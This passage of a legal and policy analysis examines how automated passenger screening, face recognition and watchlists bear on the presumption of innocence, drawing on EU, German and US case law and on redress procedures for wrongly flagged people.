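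In *Unwitting subjects of surveillance and the presumption of innocence* (2014), Jonida Milaj and Jeanne Mifsud Bonnici extend the presumption to mass data collection. According to Hadjimatheou, they argue that indiscriminate surveillance casts suspicion over whole populations. In a later textbook chapter, *Personal data and Law Enforcement Activities*, Rachovitsa and Milaj cite that article and argue that digital evidence is so hard to rebut that suspects must in practice prove their innocence. They argue that the presumption has therefore become almost a presumption of guilt.

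This describes part of what happened to Williams. Once the software and the victim had both picked him, he had to point out that he was eight inches taller than the man the police wanted. But a difference like that can also rebut a face match if investigators are willing to listen, and the prosecution would still have had to prove its case at trial. Weak testing makes the problem worse. Stoykova (2021), in *Digital Evidence*, counts the lack of reliability testing in digital forensics among the threats to the presumption during investigations.

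The argument about populations has had less success in court. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications. The judges objected that the directive covered people with no known link to serious crime, which is close to what Milaj and Mifsud Bonnici say about suspicion. But the court based its ruling on privacy and data protection, without relying on the presumption of innocence.

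The philosopher Antony Duff defends a wide reading of the presumption of innocence on moral grounds in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (2013). Hadjimatheou traces the idea to Dale Nance, who argued that civility requires people to treat one another as having met their important social obligations. Duff adds that citizens should also trust one another to keep meeting them. Withholding that trust from someone means failing to treat them as a person who can see the reasons against harming others and act on them. On this view, there are several presumptions of innocence, which protect people from unjustified mistrust as well as wrongful conviction.

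Duff's addition matters because threat screening is mostly about what people may do next. By this standard, Tomas suffers a serious wrong. For eight years the state has treated him as someone who might kill, because of what another man did. Williams has a similar complaint, since a resemblance led the police to distrust him. Elena's complaint is weaker if the officers only wanted to establish who she was.

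The wide reading needs a workable rule as well as a moral basis. The legal scholar Sommerer proposes a uniform standard of certainty for algorithmic risk assessments that lead to measures such as pretrial detention, and wants a public debate about how many false positives society will accept. Legislators could write such a standard by setting a minimum precision for each consequence of an alert, as suggested earlier.

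### Hadjimatheou's case against a right to be trusted

Hadjimatheou agrees that the presumption reaches beyond the trial but rejects trust as its basis. Duff's several presumptions are hard to apply in practice because a camera might undermine one and strengthen another, and his theory provides no way to decide which matters more. Hadjimatheou thinks that objecting to stigma or lost privacy instead, without invoking the presumption, would miss what these complaints have in common, which is that the state interferes with people on the basis of some implied criminality.

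She therefore follows the philosophers Victor Tadros and Patrick Tomlin, who see the presumption as protection against wrongful criminalisation. The state wrongfully criminalises people when it treats them as criminals, or as prone to crime, without proper grounds. Evidence provides proper grounds for a measure only if it is reliable enough and points to criminality strongly enough to justify that measure, so a conviction needs stronger evidence than an arrest.

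Hadjimatheou's main objection to the trust account is that not trusting someone is different from distrusting them. People usually need evidence to do either, and without it they reasonably adopt an attitude in between. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi calls this vigilance, which means seeking assurance when there is no earlier basis for trust. Airports check everyone because flying with strangers is potentially dangerous, and employers check the criminal records of people who want to work with children because children are vulnerable. Neither practice implies that the person being checked is probably a criminal. She argues that a state that really presumed everyone guilty would run the country like a prison.

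By the same reasoning, she concludes that mass surveillance need not criminalise anyone if it covers everybody. Criminality is by definition a departure from what a society accepts, so a state can hardly regard its whole population as criminal. Surveillance of selected people always criminalises them to some degree, because officials select them for a suspected link to crime, but it may still be justified. If reliable intelligence describes a trafficking ring whose members share an ethnic background and use a particular route, border officers who watch that route criminalise other travellers of the same background, but not wrongfully.

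She concludes that mass surveillance, as states generally practise it, undermines the presumption less than targeted surveillance does. She bases the comparison on this conceptual argument, not on a count of mistakes, and later says that she does not need to determine which kinds of surveillance are more likely to criminalise people wrongfully.

Hadjimatheou also argues that surveillance can protect the presumption by clearing innocent suspects. Researchers who study wrongful convictions blame tunnel vision, in which investigators settle on a suspect early and then look only for evidence against them. Footage or phone records that police routinely collect can interrupt this. They can also reassure innocent suspects who might otherwise confess because a conviction seems inevitable. About a quarter of the US convictions overturned by DNA evidence involved a false confession. Surveillance data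 can also help defence lawyers who get access before the data are deleted, but most British CCTV operators delete their footage within three weeks. Hadjimatheou acknowledges that this part of the argument is speculative, because nobody had yet published a study of how often surveillance data clear suspects.

She thinks governments can wrongly suspect fewer people and still keep the footage and records that might clear someone, so they don't have to choose between the two. She does not claim that clearing some suspects makes up for wrongly suspecting other people. The people wrongly suspected are not the ones who benefit, and many philosophers reject treating one person unfairly for another's gain.

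### What happens after everyone's data go in

Hadjimatheou's reassurance about mass surveillance fits a baggage scanner, which treats all passengers alike, much better than it fits a system designed to single people out. Automated screening begins with everyone's data but ends by flagging individuals, and because of the base-rate problem, most of them are innocent. Hadjimatheou says that any measure which separates people by suspected criminality criminalises them to some degree, so by her own account criminalisation starts with the alert.

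She could reply that the grounds need only be strong enough to justify the measure taken. As with the cost rule, an alert too weak to justify an hour of questioning may still justify comparing two dates of birth on a screen, which barely treats Elena as a suspect. The base-rate problem therefore leaves her definition of wrongful criminalisation intact and refutes only the idea that screening is harmless to the presumption because it covers everyone.

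Mass screening undermines the presumption of innocence less than targeted surveillance does if one measures the harm to each person, but may undermine it more if one counts the people wronged. A team that follows 40 suspects for a month may seriously wrong a few innocent people, while a screening system may slightly wrong thousands.

Her point about deviance can also be questioned, because a state that cannot consistently believe everyone is a criminal can still treat everyone as a possible one by storing their data in case it incriminates them later. The criminologist Clive Norris similarly told a House of Lords inquiry that constant data collection promotes the view that citizens cannot be trusted. The comparison with airport security doesn't fully answer Norris. Walking through a scanner gives officials the assurance they wanted and ends the check. But passengers whose travel records stay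 in a database for years can never finish giving that assurance, because each new rule or list may turn the same records into an alert.

Face matching has not always helped as she hoped. In 2016 she expected that CCTV footage, used with skilled human recognisers, would reduce the police's reliance on line-ups, and that her argument would get stronger as face recognition improved. In the Williams case, software produced the name that went into the line-up, so it helped to start the tunnel vision instead of correcting it. Her proposal to give the defence access to stored data would still have helped Williams, since phone records can show where a suspect was. It would not help Tomas, who has no trial and no defence lawyer to request the records.

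### Which harms belong to other rights

The table shows which harms each reading covers and which other right a flagged person could turn to. The "wide" reading includes both Duff's and Hadjimatheou's accounts, and the table marks where they would disagree.

| Harm | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Other right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court convicts someone because of a match, without enough proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair trial |
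| Police announce that an arrested person is guilty | No | Yes | Yes | Privacy, which includes reputation |
| An agency keeps an unconvicted person's data as if they were a convict | No | In part | Yes | Privacy |
| Officers question or ban someone because of a weak alert | No | No | Yes | Privacy, liberty |
| An agency collects everyone's data | No | No | Disputed: Hadjimatheou says not in itself | Privacy, data protection |
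| False alerts fall mainly on one group | No | No | In part | Equality |
| A listed person cannot learn or answer the reasons | No | No | In part | Fair procedure |

Privacy explains what is wrong with collecting the data better than the presumption of innocence does. Even a system that never flagged an innocent person would still read everyone's bookings, and Elena could object to that without claiming that anyone suspected her.

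Equality matters because the same alert can be weaker evidence against one person than against another. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models a score that counts markers such as arrests and pending charges. It assumes that two groups contain the same share of dangerous people but that police watch one group more closely. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent markers and that 80% of dangerous people in both groups have each one. Among innocent people, 20% have each marker in the lightly policed group and 40% in the heavily policed group. Having all five markers is then 1,024 times as common among dangerous people as among innocent people in the lightly policed group, but only 32 times as common in the heavily policed group. If one person in 10,000 is dangerous, then before human review, about 9% of people flagged with all five markers are dangerous in the lightly policed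 group, compared with 0.3% in the heavily policed group.

Under Hadjimatheou's definition, the same score could therefore give officers proper grounds to question one person but not another. Her definition covers the wrong done to each person questioned on too little evidence, but not the unfairness of a system that does this mostly to one neighbourhood, which can exist even if each check is too brief to count as a wrong. Taylor accepts that the presumption helps people contest government profiling, but warns against assuming that the most important harms from data fall on individuals who can claim a right.

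Tomas most needs a fair procedure. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), which examines how AI systems monitor financial transactions, argues that people could once contest a suspicion because they could trace it to a particular decision. When software infers suspicion from many pieces of data over time, there may be no single act to explain or official to persuade. Passenger screening raises the same difficulty, and Wernick and colleagues note that passengers often cannot see it happening. Even if the agency accepted that it must presume Tomas innocent, it would go on believing the informant until somebody showed that the informant had named the wrong man. Tomas can show this only if he knows that he is on the list and roughly why, and if someone other than the official who listed him will hear his answer.

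## What does the law require before the state acts on an alert?

European law regulates this mainly through privacy and data protection. An EU state may screen every passenger who flies in from outside the EU, but an officer must review each alert and may forward it only if it could support a reasonable suspicion. US courts say less about the screening itself and mostly ask whether an alert gave the police enough reason to stop or arrest someone.

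### The Belgian case

In July 2017 a Belgian association, Ligue des droits humains, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law that put the PNR Directive into effect. The association objected to the breadth of the data and to the collection of everyone's bookings. It also argued that screening flights within the EU indirectly brought back border controls. The Belgian court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, including whether the directive itself was valid. The Court of Justice answered them in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

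The validity questions concerned the rights to private life and data protection, not the presumption of innocence. The court held that passing personal data to an authority intrudes on these rights even if the person suffers no inconvenience. Elena could therefore complain about the use of her booking before any software flagged her. A traveller's bookings, taken together, can reveal their relationships, finances, diet and health. The court called the intrusion serious because the surveillance is continuous and covers everyone who flies.

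### Why screening survived

A state may limit these rights if the limit is set out in law, leaves their core intact, serves a recognised aim and goes no further than strictly necessary. The court found the core intact because bookings show only one part of a person's life and the directive prohibits the use of sensitive data. Fighting terrorism and serious crime was clearly a sufficient aim.

When the court considered whether screening was suitable for that aim, it accepted that the system's suitability could be limited by missed offenders and by false positives, who made up at least five in six of the people flagged. But the court did not consider the system unsuitable, because the software had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk. It added that suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly.

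Necessity was harder to show, because in 2014 the same court had struck down the directive on phone and internet records partly for covering people with no link to crime. This time the judges accepted the screening of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. They reasoned that the system is meant to find people whom nobody yet suspects, and that offenders could get around it if whole groups were exempt. That argument would also support storing everyone's phone records, since a plotter can pick a phone that nobody watches. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, points to a better ground for the distinction, states' recognised power to control their borders. The court had relied on that power in a 2017 opinion on sending passenger data to Canada. The Advocate General, who advised the court in the Belgian case, added that bookings reveal less than communications records.

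The directive also survived because EU judges must, where they can, interpret a law in a way that keeps it valid. The court read the directive's powers so narrowly that it curtailed almost all of the central provisions, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The paper asks why the judges chose this route and objects that they still upheld indiscriminate surveillance. Because of this narrow reading, a government can copy the directive word for word and still break EU law if its officers apply the broad wording as it stands.

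### Limits on flights, databases and storage

Elena's flight from Belgrade crosses the EU's outer border, so Austria may screen everyone on board. But a state may screen all its flights within the EU, such as those from Vienna to Paris, only if it has solid grounds for believing that it faces a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The screening must be temporary, though the state may extend it if the threat persists, and a court or an independent body must be able to overturn it.

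Without such a threat, the state may screen only selected flights, such as those on routes or at airports where it has specific indications of terrorism or serious crime. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), these limits also apply to other transport within the EU, including stations and seaports. If the indications are sound, selecting routes also raises the base rate, so a larger share of alerts are correct.

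The directive lets units compare bookings with "relevant databases", which could have included intelligence files and allowed units to build a detailed profile of anyone who bought a ticket. The court limited the comparison to databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have formally listed. The authorities may add people to those databases only on objective and non-discriminatory grounds. The crime must also have some link to air travel, such as smuggling drugs on a flight or flying abroad to escape prosecution.

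States may store everyone's bookings for six months. After that, they may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk, and a match that an officer has verified can count as such evidence. An officer who wrongly confirms that Elena is Jelena Markovic could therefore also cause Austria to keep her booking for years.

Police who want to look at a booking after the flight need new circumstances to justify it. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority must approve the request first, and the passenger information unit cannot fill that role because it takes part in the investigations. Serious crime cases require reasonable suspicion about the person, while terrorism cases require only objective evidence that the data could help in a particular case. Kuşkonmaz calls the terrorism standard "quite a departure" from requiring suspicion of an individual.

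### Fixed criteria and self-learning systems

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which the court read as barring self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the officer who reviews the alert has nothing to check, and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court.

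Kuşkonmaz describes the court's bar as a "de facto ban" on machine learning, while Verfassungsblog calls its exact scope debatable. The wording seems to permit a program that learns from past cases if officials test, approve and freeze it before use, because nothing then changes without human review. But if the frozen program combines hundreds of features in a way no officer can follow, both of the court's practical objections still apply. A short list of rules suggested by software and understood by officials would avoid those objections.

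The court also said that the criteria must pick out people who might reasonably be suspected, and should draw on how passengers prepare and make their journeys. They must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. A rule that flags same-day, one-way tickets bought in cash could, for instance, exempt travellers who have made the same trip several times before. If Elena visits her mother in Vienna every few months, that exemption would clear her before any officer saw her name.

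Neutral wording is not enough if a rule puts people of one religion or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. An address, for example, can stand in for either. In their regular reviews of the criteria, units must use what they have learned to reduce false positives.

### From an alert to a reasonable suspicion

Under the judgment, an officer must review each alert, and the unit may not forward it if the officer finds nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or has reason to believe that the result is discriminatory. States must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and units must document each review. The police may not make a decision that significantly affects someone based on the software's result alone. If the officer's finding differs from the software's result, the police must give preference to the officer's finding.

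If the file on Jelena Markovic gives only a year of birth, the officer has to decide whether the near match is enough to suspect Elena in particular. The judgment leaves the detailed guidance to each state, so an officer in Vienna and one in Madrid could reach different conclusions on the same facts.

The officer should look for something more than Elena's cash ticket, such as a link to a known smuggler, before forwarding her booking. The court required a further review after the software finds a match. That review would have little purpose if, as a government could argue, any passenger who fits a rule designed to pick out suspicious people were by definition reasonably suspected.

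These conditions protect Tomas less, because checking his identity will not reveal that the informant was wrong. The requirement of objective grounds for listing should help him in principle, but a passenger information unit does not normally re-examine the intelligence behind an entry in another agency's database.

### How many false positives are too many?

The court set no error rate at which screening becomes disproportionate. In Verfassungsblog, Thönnes and Vavoula also object that the judges never addressed the base-rate problem, although it came up at the hearing. They doubt that officers can examine alerts properly when thousands are false. They also warn of "selective adherence", in which reviewers accept a computer's suggestion more readily when it fits their stereotypes. An officer who dismisses most alerts may therefore look independent while still wrongly forwarding people from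 one minority.

The court also did not define a true positive, and a limit on errors would mean little without that definition. The five-in-six figure covers only the alerts that officers rejected on review. In a hypothetical example, officers confirm 170 of 1,000 alerts, 30 of those lead to a criminal investigation and two end in a conviction. The precision of the original alerts is then 17%, 3% or 0.2%, depending on which outcome counts as a true positive.

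A defender of the judgment can reply that proportionality applies to the whole system. The court weighed the seriousness of the intrusion against the importance of the aim, taking into account the safeguards that follow an alert. One system might be wrong in 95% of its alerts but lead only to an officer comparing two dates of birth. Another might be wrong in half of its alerts and lead straight to an arrest. A single ceiling of 80% on false alerts would ban the first system and permit the second, even though the second does more harm to the people it wrongly flags.

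The reply is a good argument against one ceiling for every system, but it gives judges no way to tell whether a particular system has failed. The court relied on screening having identified some risky passengers, without saying how many or whether the police would have found them anyway. German officers confirmed about one alert in 340 in the system's first seven months, and nothing in the judgment indicates whether that rate is acceptable. A separate minimum precision for each consequence, as suggested earlier for legislation, would answer the objection to a single ceiling. The records the court requires of each review are a start toward measuring precision, but units would also have to follow up the cases they forward.

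### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the software as well as the use of data. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Recital 42 links the ban to the presumption of innocence and states that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". It lists nationality, place of birth, debt and type of car among the features that cannot support such a prediction on their own.

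This is close to the wide reading of the presumption, because it protects people who have not been charged from predictions about what they will do. But a recital only explains a law and helps courts interpret it, so anyone challenging a system has to show that it falls within Article 5 itself.

The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Detectives who have found a suspect's fingerprints at a burglary may use software to help them compare that burglary with others, but they may not score a whole town by age, debt and address and treat the highest scorers as likely burglars.

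The ban covers only scores based "solely" on a profile, so a police force could add a fact about conduct, such as a recent arrest, and argue that the ban no longer applies. The Act classes systems of this kind as high-risk instead of banning them. But the added fact might hardly affect the score, so a court would have to look at how the score is calculated to decide whether the ban applies.

The ban is most relevant to learned risk scores, and several of the alerts described so far probably fall outside it. Matching Elena's name to a list does not predict that she will commit a crime. The rule about cash tickets may not count as AI, because the Act's definition is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

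High-risk systems include many that police and border agencies use to profile people, assess their risk or identify them remotely by their faces. The makers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and state how accurate the systems are. The systems must log their operation and allow effective human oversight, and under the Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias. For remote face identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this requirement for police and border work where it would be disproportionate. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but, like the court, sets no maximum error rate.

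The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027. Under the Act's original text, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in service before the duties begin into compliance, unless a system's design changes significantly before then.

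AI that a state uses exclusively for national security is outside the Act, whichever body operates it. Article 5 therefore does not apply to an intelligence service that uses a learned score only to choose whom to watch, but a police force that uses the same software to investigate crime must obey the ban. The PNR Directive has no equivalent exemption for passenger data collected under it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Belgium could not let its intelligence services use those data for general monitoring, because the directive permits their use only to fight terrorism and serious crime.

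### Germany ties the intrusion to the threat

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed a more graduated test in its judgment of 16 February 2023 on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link their databases and analyse them automatically. Hesse was already using software from the US company Palantir. The laws allowed such analysis to prevent serious crimes without requiring enough evidence that any particular crime was likely.

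The judges identified two separate intrusions. First, police reuse data collected for another purpose, such as a witness's details from an old case. Second, the analysis produces new knowledge about people, including connections that no officer had noticed. The court recognised that this could draw people who had done nothing into an investigation if the software misled the police.

The seriousness of the second intrusion depends on the data and the method. A simple comparison of a few records about convicted people intrudes relatively little. An open-ended search through many databases, including those with victims and witnesses, intrudes much more, and self-learning software can make the intrusion more serious. The most intrusive analysis is lawful only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when facts already point to a sufficiently specific danger.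 The police may use less intrusive methods in response to earlier signs of danger or to protect somewhat less important interests.

Unlike the cost rule described earlier, the German test counts the harm the analysis does to everyone in the databases, even if it flags none of them. A police force that searches fewer databases or uses a simpler method may begin the analysis at an earlier stage. But the test sets no limit on how many of the resulting alerts may be wrong.

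The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023. Hesse rewrote its law that summer. Bavaria gave its police a similar power in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg's parliament followed in November 2025. At the start of 2026, police in Hesse, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia were using Palantir software. The federal police agencies still had no comparable power, although the federal interior ministry had drafted a law to give them one in 2025. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, has challenged Bavaria's law in the Constitutional Court, which may have to decide how specific the danger must be under the new wording.

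### The United States asks about the stop or arrest

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. US courts have traditionally held that it does not protect records people give to a company, such as an airline, although the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location data in 2018. Constitutional disputes about alerts therefore usually begin when an officer acts on one. A stop requires reasonable suspicion, and an arrest requires probable cause, a stronger standard. At the border, officers may conduct routine searches without any suspicion, so Elena would have little basis to object if the same thing happened to her on arrival in New York.

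A database result can be enough to justify a stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a pickup truck's number plate and learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked. He stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one, because it is reasonable to infer that a vehicle's owner is driving unless something suggests otherwise. The record linked a specific truck to a specific offence, whereas a passenger's risk score usually isn't tied to a particular offence.

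In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, on 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith in Kentucky held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, alleging that the detective had relied only on a face match. The judge refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that protects officials who have not violated clearly established law.

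The ruling also concerns what police tell a judge when they apply for a warrant. Meredith saw good reason to believe that the judge who issued the warrant would have refused it if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. The decision only allows the case to continue, and other courts do not have to follow it.

The word "uncorroborated" leaves open whether the second piece of evidence must be independent of the face match. When Trevis Williams was arrested in New York, the victim's identification appeared to corroborate the match but largely repeated it. If any second piece of evidence satisfies the rule, police can comply with it and still arrest the wrong person. A stricter rule would require evidence that does not depend on the resemblance.

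A lawsuit also comes after the harm. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports the case of Angela Lipps, who spent six months in jail after AI software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She maintains her innocence and sued in September 2026. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would apply earlier, by limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

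## How can a wrongly flagged person clear their name?

In the United States, travellers can use a redress programme to correct a wrong flag or listing. Those whom officers keep confusing with someone on the terrorist watchlist can usually get the mistake fixed. Those who are wrongly on the list themselves have a much harder task, because officials seldom confirm the listing or explain the evidence for it. In the EU, a data protection authority can inspect a person's police file on their behalf.

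### How a name gets onto the US watchlist

The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs with other departments, keeps the watchlist. US agencies and foreign allies can nominate people for the list, according to *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The center accepts or rejects each nomination without involving a judge.

To add someone to the watchlist, staff normally need enough identifying details to recognise the person and a reasonable suspicion that the person is, has been or intends to be involved in terrorism, which includes preparing or aiding it. A police stop based on reasonable suspicion is usually brief and obvious to the person stopped, but a watchlist entry can last for years without the person learning of it.

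GAO describes five groups within the list:

| Group | Who is in it | Examples of consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspects who also meet a further test, such as posing a threat to an aircraft | No flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Suspects who meet further criteria that the government keeps secret | Extra airport checks, possibly an armed air marshal on the flight |
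| Expanded Selectee List | Suspects who meet only the basic standard | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Suspects who fit neither the No Fly nor the Selectee List | Permanent residents may lose the chance of citizenship or re-entry |
| Exceptions | People below the standard who have a connection to a suspect | Citizens may lose access to quicker airport lanes |

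The exceptions could include a suspect's flatmate who has done nothing wrong. Agencies also consult the watchlist when they issue passports, visas and security clearances or run background checks on gun buyers, although a listing does not automatically disqualify anyone. GAO reported in January 2026 that state and local police check people against the watchlist during traffic stops and must call the center to find out whether a possible match is correct.

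In August 2024, about 1.1 million people were on the watchlist. Fewer than 6,000 of them were US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents). These figures come from a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog whose members can read classified files. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* analyses the report.

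Another common figure, two million, comes from CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people*, a 2023 investigation based on court records, government documents and interviews. If both figures were counts of the same thing, the list would have shrunk by almost half within a year, which is unlikely. One person can have several records under different spellings or aliases, so the larger figure may be a count of records. It may also include people in the classified database that feeds the watchlist. Neither explanation is confirmed, but the board had direct access to the government's data, so its figure is the better one for the number of people.

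### The redress programme, step by step

Suppose Elena flies to New York and US officers confuse her with a woman on the watchlist. She fills in an online form for the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, or DHS TRIP. The TSA, which runs the programme, asks the Threat Screening Center whether she is on the list. About 98% of inquiries have no connection to anyone on the list, according to a government document that Judge Cornelia Pillard cites in the D.C. Circuit case. Elena receives a letter and may get a seven-digit redress number. If she enters the number whenever she books a ticket, the software can distinguish her from the other woman.

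When the applicant really is on the list, the center consults the agency that nominated them about whether the evidence still supports the entry. The center can then keep the entry, move the person to a less restrictive group, or remove them.

The redress process would probably do little for Tomas, whom an informant confused with somebody else. Suppose he is an American on the Selectee List. He can describe his airport searches on the form, but the reply will not tell him whether he is on the list, let alone that an informant named him. The agency may therefore simply reread the false report and find it as convincing as before.

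US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List can go further if an airline has refused to let them board:

1. The TSA tells the person that they are on the No Fly List and offers more information.
2. If the person asks for it, the center prepares an unclassified summary of its reasons, where it considers this possible.
3. The person may reply and send evidence. The center then either removes them or recommends that they stay on the list.
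4. The head of the TSA decides whether to remove the person, keep them on the list or ask the center for more information.
5. The person may ask a federal appeals court to review that decision.

Tomas would therefore have a better chance of learning about the informant's mistake if the government thought he was more dangerous. But only nine US persons asked why they were on the No Fly List between December 2021 and September 2023. By then, the government had moved one to a less restrictive group, and the other eight cases were still open. One person asked the head of the TSA for a decision, and the TSA closed that case without removing the person from the list.

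### What 289 inquiries led to

US persons sent the programme about 20,000 inquiries over the same 22 months. GAO found that only 289 of them were related to the watchlist. Many of the others had a different cause, such as a random check.

Of those 289 inquiries, 171 did not change the person's status, 88 led to removal from the watchlist and 9 led to a downgrade. The other 21 came from people whom officers had mistaken for someone on the list. About a third of the 268 inquiries from people who were on the list ended in removal.

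This does not mean that a third of the watchlist is wrong. Someone with a clear case for removal may be more likely to apply than someone planning an attack. Some removals also reflect changed circumstances, such as the end of a contact with a suspect, rather than a mistake in the original listing. US persons make up only about 0.5% of the list, so their results are weak evidence about the foreigners who make up the rest.

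The 171 unchanged cases do not prove accuracy either, because the center decided most of them without an informed reply from the person concerned.

Complaints are also a poor guide to how many people the watchlist affects, because travellers can't tell from an airport search whether a listing, a rule or chance led to it.

The center is supposed to review the entries of US persons twice a year, yet 88 people came off the list only after complaining. The reviews may have missed errors, but some of these people may have supplied new facts, and others may have applied shortly before a routine review would have cleared them. GAO recommended that the center monitor whether it carries out these reviews on time, and that the agencies set overall time limits for redress inquiries, including those about the No Fly List. Of GAO's 24 recommendations, 23 were still open in August 2025.

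### Does the Constitution require a fair hearing?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure, called due process, before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. A court will therefore consider whether the redress programme is fair only after a person on the watchlist shows that the listing took away one of these.

In *Elhady v. Kable*, 23 US citizens who said they were on the watchlist challenged the redress programme, describing long searches and questioning at airports and borders. A trial judge in Virginia ruled in 2019 that the programme did not give them due process. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, reversed that ruling in 2021, holding that delays and inconvenience did not take away the citizens' freedom to travel.

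The citizens also complained about damage to their reputations. Under the "stigma-plus" rule in US law, such damage supports a due process claim only if the government has also taken away a legal right or status. The Fourth Circuit found no such loss, and noted that the government had not made the citizens' watchlist status public. This secrecy, which makes a false entry so hard to correct, also weakened their case.

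People on the No Fly List have had more success. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a judge in Oregon ruled that the redress programme at the time violated due process because people barred from flying could not find out whether they were on the list. The government responded in 2015 by adding the extra stages.

### Taking someone off the list does not end the lawsuit

The government can also remove a person from the list after they sue, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, learned while abroad that he was on the No Fly List. According to The Washington Times (2024), he flew home on a private jet in 2015. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed his case that year and kept him on the list, but the government removed him a year later.

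An FBI official then told the court that the government would not put Fikre back on the list "based on the currently available information", and the trial judge dismissed his case. The Ninth Circuit's *Yonas Fikre v. FBI* (2022) reversed the dismissal. The appeals judges objected that the official had neither disclosed why Fikre had been on the list nor ruled out relisting him if he did the same thing again (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2024).

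The Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) that the case could continue. Otherwise, the government could keep courts from judging a weak listing by taking anyone who challenged it off the list. But the Court did not decide whether Fikre's listing was lawful. According to Papers, Please!'s *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward*, Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh added that the ruling does not routinely require the government to disclose classified information.

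The ruling soon helped Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran who is on the watchlist and used to be on the No Fly List. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived his No Fly claims because of *Fikre* and also let him challenge his place on the wider watchlist. According to Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025), Long says that the TSA refused him credentials he needed to work as a truck driver. His due-process claim may be stronger than the ones in *Elhady*, because losing access to an occupation is closer to losing a legal right than waiting at an airport is. But so far the court has decided only that he may pursue the claim.

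### Khalid's case and the evidence he could not see

Two rulings from April 2026 show how the extra stages work in practice. Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, first faced enhanced airport checks in 2012, when he was 16 or 17. FBI agents then questioned him about his contacts in Pakistan. In 2019 he could not board a flight from Pakistan to the United States, so he applied to the redress programme and later asked for reasons.

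In January 2022 officials sent Khalid a summary that mentioned his "association with a known terrorist organization" and doubts about his candour in the 2012 interview. He replied that he had told the truth and had no links to terrorists. That June, the head of the TSA kept him on the No Fly List.

In *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision and found the procedure fair. US courts judge fairness by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. The court held that national security outweighed Khalid's interest in flying, partly because he could still travel by other means. Those means are of limited use to Khalid, who lives in Pakistan and might have to fly to a country bordering the United States and enter by road.

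The judges read secret evidence that neither Khalid nor his lawyers could see, and decided that it gave the TSA adequate grounds. They asked whether a reasonable person might accept the evidence, and did not decide for themselves whether Khalid was dangerous. He believed that the listing probably rested on false statements by his estranged mother. If he was right, he had a reply to the evidence, but he could not know that those statements were the evidence against him.

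More specific reasons can help a traveller clear their name. The court mentions that officials told another traveller, Tarhuni, they were concerned about his trips to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He sent a detailed account of what he had done there, and they removed him from the No Fly List.

Khalid also sued over his place on the wider watchlist, and in *Khalid v. Blanche* the D.C. Circuit rejected that case by two votes to one. Only an appeals court may overturn a TSA decision about the No Fly List. Since everyone on the No Fly List must also be on the watchlist, a trial court that removed Khalid from the watchlist would in effect overturn the TSA's decision. The majority concluded that he must get off the No Fly List before a trial court can consider his place on the watchlist.

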